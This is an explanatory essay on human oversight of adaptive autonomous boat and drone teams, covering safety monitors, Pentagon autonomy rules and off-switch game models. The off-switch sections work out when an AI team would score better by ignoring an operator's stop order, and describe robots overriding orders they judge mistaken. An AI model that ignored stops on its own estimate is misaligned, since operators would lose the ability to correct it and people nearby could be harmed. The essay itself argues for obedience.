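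Kendall is giving an opinion rather than reporting a study, and winning simulated battles does not show that pilots can recognise faults. Still, people can learn from practice with automated teams when to send a swarm its next command, and search-and-rescue operators said they trusted their robots more after watching them work alone. More trust helps only if the team is reliable, so practice should include faults as well as correct manoeuvres that look wrong. A simulator can also replay a mission without the operator's interruption, which would have shown the harbour operator the skiffs she never saw.

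Practice can teach operators to interrupt too readily if it contains too many faults. Suppose half of the strange episodes in the simulator are faults, and the operator sees a movement that is twice as common among faults as among correct manoeuvres. The chance of a fault is then 67%. If only 5% of strange episodes at sea are faults, the chance after the same movement is less than 10%. Instructors need many faults in the simulator to teach her what each kind looks like, so they should also tell her how rare faults are on real patrols.

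An operator can't watch everything a team might do, so somebody has to choose what to show her. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, suggest showing people the situations in which the choice of action matters most to the policy. One way to find them is to compare the value the policy gives its best action with the average value of all its actions. For example:

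| Situation | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty water | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Three matching returns to the right | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

An operator would learn little from watching the boat in empty water, because almost any action would work about as well there. The situation in which she later stopped the manoeuvre is critical, meaning that the boat's choice of action matters much more, and a short demonstration of it would have prepared her. In user studies, Huang and colleagues found that seeing a policy's critical states helped people decide whether to use the policy and when to take control from it.

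The method can also reveal bad policies. If a boat's policy gives nearly the same value to entering a swimming area as to going round it, that situation won't appear among the critical states. An operator who expected to see it there would have good reason to distrust the boat near swimmers. But she has to notice that it is missing, which is harder than noticing a visible error. For a team, the list could become very long, because some situations may be critical only for a particular combination of boats.

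### When an update undoes what the operator has learned

What operators learn in practice applies to the team as it was when they practised. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update that makes an AI system more accurate can still make the person and the system perform worse together, when the new version fails in places where the old one was reliable.

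Suppose a patrol's software handles 80 of 100 situations correctly, and all 20 failures happen in fog. The operator has learned to take over in fog, where she gets 16 of the 20 right, so together they handle 96 correctly. Engineers then release a version that handles 90 correctly. It makes no mistakes in fog but fails in 10 situations with heavy shipping traffic that the old version handled correctly.

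| | Software alone | Operator and software together |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 96 |
| New version, operator keeps her old habits | 90 | 86 |
| New version, after she has learned its weakness | 90 | 98 |

The operator still takes over in fog out of habit, so she mistakenly interrupts the software 20 times and gets 4 of those situations wrong. She also trusts the software in heavy traffic, where she misses all 10 faults. Once she learns to take over in heavy traffic instead of in fog, she gets 8 of those 10 right, and she and the software do better together than they ever have.

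Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. They propose adding a training penalty for errors the old version did not make. This may reduce accuracy, but users can keep more of what they have learned.

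Their work deals with separate updates to systems that advise people. A team that keeps adapting could cause its operator the same problem repeatedly. Suppose each change has the effect in the table, and the operator needs 40 missions to learn the new weakness. If the software changes every 200 missions, she and the team handle about 96% of situations correctly on average, the same as if nobody had updated the software. If it changes every 50 missions, the average falls to about 88%. If it changes every 40 missions or fewer, she never catches up and the average stays at 86%.

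Software for combat aircraft can change much faster than that. Defense News reports that Kendall recalled flying in an F-16 with AI software. He said its testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations overnight and adjusted the software for another flight the next day. The engineers could use the same simulations to prepare the pilot, by running the old and new versions through identical situations and showing him, before he takes off, the critical ones in which the two act differently. When a team learns during a mission, there is no time for such a briefing, so its operator would have to judge the new behaviour from what the display shows at that moment.

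## Letting a team adapt while a commander keeps authority

However good her display and training, an operator who has to judge new behaviour on the spot will sometimes stop a correct manoeuvre. How often she faces that choice depends on the commander's rules about what the team may do without asking and when the operator should step in. Those rules have to allow for three things:

1. A team can adapt only if it is free to choose its own methods.
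2. A commander who answers for the team must be able to stop it.
3. If the operator stops whatever looks strange, the team can use only methods she already knows, and its freedom to adapt brings no benefit.

A team can adapt while a commander keeps authority, because the harm comes from how an operator uses the power to stop the team, not from her having it. A commander can keep that power while making fewer decisions depend on an operator recognising a manoeuvre she has never seen.

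### Commander's intent and named plays

Armed forces already do this with people and call it mission command. The commander sets the intent, the resources and the limits, and subordinates change their method when the situation changes. A human captain ordered to "keep small craft out of the port until the tanker sails at dawn" understands several things the order does not spell out, for example that she should not chase a skiff ten miles out to sea. She can also repeat her plan back to the commander before she leaves, so that he can correct any misunderstanding.

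Software needs the same intent expressed in numbers. In their 2012 chapter, Lange and colleagues planned to represent it as a set of utility functions, which convert outcomes into scores. Suppose the designers award 10 points for each craft the boats identify and deduct 1 point for each minute that part of the approach is uncovered. The boats would then leave a gap for nine minutes to identify one piece of driftwood. A human captain would probably see that this was a bad trade, but the software would apply the scores as written. In place of the captain's repeated plan, the commander could have the team show her in a simulator what it would do with two matching radar returns, with three, or with one boat missing, though she would find disagreements only in the cases she thought to try.

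In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed that operators delegate by calling plays, as a sports team does. A play is a task template that the operator and the software both know by name. The operator can leave the details to the software or fill in some of them herself. In the harbour, she might call "converge" and specify which boats should take part and for how long. If the commander had also authorised the boats to start that play themselves, four boats heading for one point would have matched a play the operator knew.

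Plays cover only tactics that somebody has already named. If a learning team discovers a manoeuvre outside the list, it must either not use it or use it without a name, in which case the operator again sees behaviour she does not recognise. A software update can also change how a team performs a play without changing the play's name.

### Limits enforced by a monitor

A commander can let the team choose its method and fix only what it must never do. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force project that does this for simulated satellites that inspect or dock with other satellites. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the manoeuvres. A separate program, the monitor, checks every command before it reaches the thrusters. It can enforce 14 limits at once, such as keeping a safe distance, preserving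 battery charge and not pointing sensitive sensors at the Sun.

When a command would break a limit, one kind of monitor switches to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. Another kind makes the smallest possible correction:

actual command = the permitted command closest to the one the network chose

If a boat could not exceed 8 knots near a ferry berth, the monitor would pass a command for 6 knots unchanged and reduce a command for 12 to 8. A boat travelling at 12 knots cannot slow down instantly, so the monitor would have to start slowing it before it reached the berth.

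The project's prototype display lets an operator rank the limits, change their values or switch them off. She can also choose among networks with different priorities, such as saving fuel, or override the network with scripted commands. A timeline is meant to show when and why the monitor intervened. With such a system, the harbour operator could concentrate on whether a strange manoeuvre served the mission, without having to wonder whether it would end in a collision with a ferry.

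The monitor doesn't help with that question, because boats could lose skiffs on purpose to earn more points without breaking any speed or distance limit. The monitor also depends on accurate positions. If a false satellite signal shifted a boat's calculated position, the boat could enter a swimming area while the monitor showed it outside.

Hobbs and colleagues found that a network trained with a monitor can come to depend on it to take over in dangerous situations, unless training penalises the network for each intervention. If an operator then switched off a limit during a mission, the network might behave much more dangerously than it ever had in training. The project has tested its networks and monitors but has left operator studies for later, so it has no results yet on whether people interrupt less when a monitor is running.

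### Choosing which parts may learn

Layered learning divides a task into levels and trains each one separately. In their 2013 paper, Lange and colleagues suggested three possible levels for a naval team: identifying what the sensors have found, planning the patrols, and steering each vehicle. They took the idea from robot soccer, where one system had learned in this order:

1. A neural network learned to intercept a moving ball.
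2. A decision tree learned when a pass was safe, using players that could already intercept.
3. Reinforcement learning used the decision tree's confidence in each possible pass to learn what to do with the ball.

In a later version, each level passes requests to the one below it in a fixed format. The planning level might request a boat at a certain position, and the steering level would work out how to get it there. The fixed format lets engineers replace a learned level with a scripted one, or the reverse, without rebuilding the rest. A commander could allow learning in patrol planning and forbid it in steering. If a boat then started to zigzag, the operator would know that either the planning level had requested it or something was wrong, because the steering level could not have learned a new habit.

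The harbour manoeuvre would have been harder to judge, because it came from the planning level, where the commander would most want the team to adapt. She could have locked that level too, but the boats would then have stayed in their lanes. Mistakes can also pass from one level to the next. If the identification level misidentified driftwood as skiffs, a good planner would still send four boats to meet it. Layered learning may therefore help an operator trace the source of a strange manoeuvre more than it helps her decide whether the manoeuvre is right. The 2013 paper proposes the approach for naval teams but does not test it on one.

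### Decisions too fast for people

Some decisions have to happen before a person could consider them. For these, Lange and colleagues proposed in 2012 to use Rainbow, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University for computer systems that reconfigure themselves. An earlier experiment had used it to bring extra servers online when a video conferencing service ran into trouble. Applied to unmanned vehicles, it works as follows:

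1. Probes report each vehicle's position, fuel and other properties.
2. Rainbow compares these reports with constraints that people have set.
3. If the team violates a constraint, Rainbow chooses a strategy, which is a prepared combination of tactics, and carries it out.
4. It keeps checking and adjusts again if necessary.

In a simulated test, vehicles entered a square area at one corner. Each could detect anything within a tenth of the square's width. The team needed a detection score of at least 0.8, based on how many straight horizontal and vertical paths across the square the sensors covered. If two vehicles' sensors overlapped, Rainbow moved vehicles apart. If none overlapped and the score was still too low, it added another vehicle. The team reached 0.8 by step 150.

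A person using this system would set the required level of detection and decide how much fuel it was worth, but would not direct individual vehicles. Her authority would lie mainly in those settings, because by the time she objected to a fast decision, Rainbow would already have carried it out. A badly chosen constraint could therefore do a lot of damage. Even the simple constraint in the test has a gap, because four vehicles spaced along a diagonal could cover 80% of the horizontal and vertical paths while watching only about 13% of the area. An intruder could slip between two of them by steering diagonally.

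The test used tactics written by hand, so an observer could look up what each one did. The researchers hoped to add learned tactics later, and had not yet tested the system with broken vehicles or with a person changing the goals during a mission. They wrote that the strategies would have to become more adaptable while remaining recognisable to a commander. Rainbow can choose quickly among tactics, but an operator would still have to judge the unfamiliar ones.

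### Unintended and unexpected behaviour in the official rules

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI. One of them requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This requires only that somebody be able to stop the system, and unintended behaviour means behaviour that conflicts with what the commander wanted. An operator might misread the principle as an instruction to stop anything she did not expect.

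| | Operator expected it | Operator did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the commander's intent** | Boats patrol their lanes on a quiet night | Four boats leave their lanes to meet the skiffs |
| **Conflicts with the commander's intent** | Boats stay in their lanes while skiffs come through | Boats lose skiffs on purpose to score more points |

An operator who stopped all unexpected behaviour would recall the boats if they went to meet the skiffs, but would do nothing if the boats stayed in their lanes and let the skiffs through.

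The principle does not define "unintended", but the Pentagon has defined a related term in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version, which defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition compares the damage with what people intended, regardless of whether they foresaw how the system would act.

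The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* refers to prediction in one place, where it requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" against an enemy who adapts. A strict reading could rule out any tactic the testers had not seen. An adaptive team could meet the requirement under a more workable reading, in which testers must be able to anticipate what the system will achieve and what limits it will stay within, but not every manoeuvre.

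The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon policy does not require a human to authorise each engagement, according to the think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, although an army colonel who worked on defence against drones said in 2021 that it did. A commander can therefore exercise judgement by setting the conditions for an attack beforehand, but the directive does not specify how much she should delegate.

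Three other provisions matter for adaptive teams:

- If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The rule thus treats asking as an acceptable alternative to stopping.
- An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms change so much that they fall outside what the reviewers approved. A team that keeps learning could cross that line without anyone deciding to modify it.
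- The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. It would cover the harbour boats only if they carried weapons, whereas the 2020 principles apply to the Pentagon's AI in general.

This text may not stay in force for long. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could weaken testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest one available to the public.

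International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, but they remain divided over whether any rules should be legally binding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Without one, nobody can know whether any future rules would still apply to a team after it learns new tactics.

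### The off-switch game

The arrangements so far assume that the team obeys when the operator stops it. If operators make so many mistaken interruptions, a team designed to serve the commander might do better by sometimes ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine this with a simple model. A robot has to maximise the benefit to a human but is not certain what would benefit her. It has three options:

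- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it.
- It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the human always knows what is good for her, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. If the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than the other options.

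Suppose a manoeuvre gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting for a perfect operator is worth 9, since she would prevent all the losses. For an operator who makes mistakes, let f be the chance that she stops a correct manoeuvre and m the chance that she lets a bad one pass. Waiting for her is then worth

9(1 − f) − 5m

The operator in the earlier worked example stopped 30% of correct episodes (f = 0.3) and missed 20% of faults (m = 0.2). Waiting for her has a value of 5.3, so the team should defer to her even though most of her interruptions are mistaken. If m stays at 0.2, deferring remains the better choice until f exceeds about 0.44. If she stopped half of all correct episodes, the value of waiting would fall to 3.5, and a team that trusted its own figures would do better to ignore her.

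Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the human allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means poorer judgement. With β at 10, she would allow the correct manoeuvre 73% of the time and the bad one less than 1% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 6.5. With β at 50, she would allow them 55% and 27% of the time, and waiting would be worth only 3.6.

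The more certain the robot is, the less reason it has to defer. If the team put the manoeuvre's chance of success at 0.99 instead of 0.9, and m were still 0.2, it would defer only to an operator who stopped fewer than about 4% of correct manoeuvres. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then propose poor actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that resists being switched off and one too inefficient to be useful.

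In this model, a machine should not always obey. In one of its examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the toddler knows less than the car about almost everything relevant to the journey, while a trained operator may know things about the mission that the boats do not.

### When the team's own estimate is wrong

The case for ignoring a poor operator depends on the team's estimate of a 0.9 chance of success being accurate. The table shows the results for other probabilities of success if the operator stops half of all correct manoeuvres and fails to stop 20% of bad ones.

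| True chance of success | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for this operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 | 4.25 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 0.80 | −2 | 2 |

Waiting is better whenever the true chance is below about 0.89, so a team that estimates it at 0.9 will decide wrongly if its estimate is too high by little more than one percentage point. If 0.9 is correct, the team loses 0.5 per manoeuvre by waiting for this operator, whereas it loses 4 by ignoring her if the true figure is 0.8. The team would also need good estimates of f and m, which are hard to get from ordinary patrols.

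The team may also be wrong about what the commander wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses her orders to estimate what she values, then does what it estimates she would value most, even if she has just ordered something else. If its model includes everything she might care about, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys, and its advantage is largest with people who make the most mistakes. It has to disobey sometimes to gain this advantage, because a robot that always obeys can only do as well as its orders.

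A model that leaves something out can reverse this result. Suppose a boat's software assumes that the commander cares only about detecting craft and saving fuel. Staying put scores 5 on both, and moving away scores 3. The operator orders the boat to move because a ferry is coming. If the software assumes that more of each is better, no weighting of the two could make moving the better choice. It would treat her order as a mistake, and the boat would stay in the ferry's path.

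In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots missing this kind of information obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra information in their models obeyed more than necessary but eventually performed as well as possible. The researchers therefore recommend including too much in the model rather than too little.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) while checking whether its model can account for each order taken alone. If the model often fails to do so, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They think robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

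### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the human has all the information the robot has. The harbour operator did not know about the radar returns, and the boats may have had no information about the ferry. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly rational human should not always have the final say in such cases.

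In the paper's example, a person wants a software assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, but the assistant knows only whether its code works on the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old system** | +3 | −5 |
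| **Computer runs the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. She then does best to refuse if she has the old system and agree if she has the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system immediately and asks only about code for the new system, the average rises to 1.75. Running code for the old system without asking does little harm when it is wrong, and when the assistant does ask, she can infer that the code is for the new system.

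If either side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person better information can mean that the assistant should ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the average result rose from 1 to 1.33 when the person was told exactly which version she had, but the assistant had to ask less often to achieve it. Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also reduce how often it should ask. But if it can pass on everything it knows, it can always defer without reducing the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that, in a related model, the human has no incentive to lie in her messages to the robot.

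For the harbour, this suggests letting the boats act without asking when a mistake would do little harm, and having them ask when it would do serious harm. It also supports sending the operator the radar returns. Garber and colleagues assume that asking has no drawbacks and that there is only one decision, but neither is true at sea. In their model, a robot that acts without asking has also disabled its off switch. A commander can instead let the boats leave their lanes without permission but still require them to stop when the operator tells them to.

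### Asking, narrowing limits and pausing one boat

An operator also has choices other than stopping the whole manoeuvre or letting it continue.

| Response | If the manoeuvre is correct | If it is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the reason | The team may lose a little time | The fault continues until she acts on the answer, which may be misleading |
| Narrow the limits | The team continues with less time or space | The limits reduce the possible damage |
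| Pause one boat | The other three can continue | The fault continues unless she pauses the right boat |
| Recall all four boats | The team abandons the manoeuvre | The fault ends if the boats can still obey |

In the invented example, suppose that asking for a reason reduces the operator's chance of stopping a correct manoeuvre from 30% to 10%, and that she still misses 20% of bad ones. The value rises from 5.3 to 7.1 before counting the delay, so asking is worthwhile if the delay lowers the value by less than 1.8. During an attack the delay may lower it by much more, because the skiffs keep moving.

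Narrower limits can be even more useful. The operator might let the boats go east but tell them to stay clear of the rocks and return within 15 minutes. If this reduced the possible loss from 50 to 20 without reducing the gain, the manoeuvre would be worth 7 with no further checks. That is more than the team would achieve by waiting for approval from an operator who stops 30% of correct manoeuvres. But the limits have to address the right danger, since staying clear of the rocks would not help if the fault was leaving a gap for the skiffs.

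Pausing a boat is safest when the others do not depend on it. If the operator paused one of the four boats in the east, the other three would still have enough matching radar returns to continue, but if she paused two, the rest would return to their lanes. She could use the pause to check that one boat's position against the harbour radar.

An operator can influence a large swarm without giving it a direct order. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, recommend that a swarm treat the operator's input as additional information. They tested 100 simulated robots in a honeybee-like swarm of the kind described earlier. Without human help, the swarm mostly found the best site in eight of ten environments, apart from robots lost in traps. In the other two, about 70% of the robots settled on a worse site that was closer to their starting point. The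 operator could use a beacon to draw some of them further out, where they would still assess what they found.

Crandall and colleagues hypothesise that the more influence an operator has, the less well a swarm will tolerate faults, including her own mistakes, but they have not measured this. A suggestion that the swarm can outweigh is also a poor way to prevent an imminent collision, so the operator would still need a stop command that the robots always obey.

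### Delegation before the mission

A team that decides for itself when to obey creates an accountability problem, even if its estimates are good. Under another of the Pentagon's 2020 principles, its personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. Suppose a boat ignored a stop because its software calculated that the operator was too often wrong, and then hit a fishing vessel. The operator had tried to prevent the collision, the commander had not authorised the boat to ignore her, and the engineers who wrote the software knew nothing about the fishing vessel. Each of them might bear some blame, but nobody with authority over the mission would have decided to risk ignoring the stop.

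Critics could reply that obeying the operator does not always serve the commander, who also answers for skiffs that reach the port because an operator stopped the right manoeuvre. This is a good reason for the commander to give the team more freedom, but not for the team to take that freedom for itself during the mission, when a wrong estimate could lead it to ignore the one person who had noticed the mistake.

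The commander can do the same calculation beforehand with better evidence. She can run simulated patrols to measure how often each type of manoeuvre succeeds, and test her operators with both faults and strange but correct manoeuvres to measure how often they make each kind of mistake. She can also compare the simulation results with the predictions of the team's software. If it predicted a 90% success rate and achieved 80%, she would know not to rely on its confidence, which the team might not discover during a patrol.

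She could then set rules such as these:

- The boats may leave their lanes without asking if at least three radar returns agree.
- They must ask before they enter the ferry channel.
- The operator should let an authorised manoeuvre run for ten minutes unless a boat approaches a limit or she has specific evidence of a fault.
- The boats must obey every stop.

If an operator stops too many correct manoeuvres, the commander can retrain her, change her instructions or remove the need for her approval in certain situations. Any of these could reduce mistaken interruptions without giving the team permission to ignore her. If something goes wrong, the rules also make the cause easier to find, because investigators can compare what happened with what the commander authorised.

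Rules set in advance will not cover every situation, which is why the commander wanted an adaptive team. She therefore also needs a default for manoeuvres nobody foresaw. The team could ask the operator and, if it got no reply within a minute, send two boats to investigate instead of four. That would leave more of the approach covered if the manoeuvre turned out to be a mistake, though two boats might not be enough to stop the skiffs.

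The default matters most when the team loses contact with its operator. By jamming the radio, an enemy could hold the boats in place if they have to wait for an answer, or remove the operator's power to stop them if they may carry on without one. For an unarmed patrol, the commander might reasonably let the boats continue within narrow limits. Under the 2023 directive, armed boats would have to break off an engagement if they could neither finish it within the limits she intended nor reach the operator.
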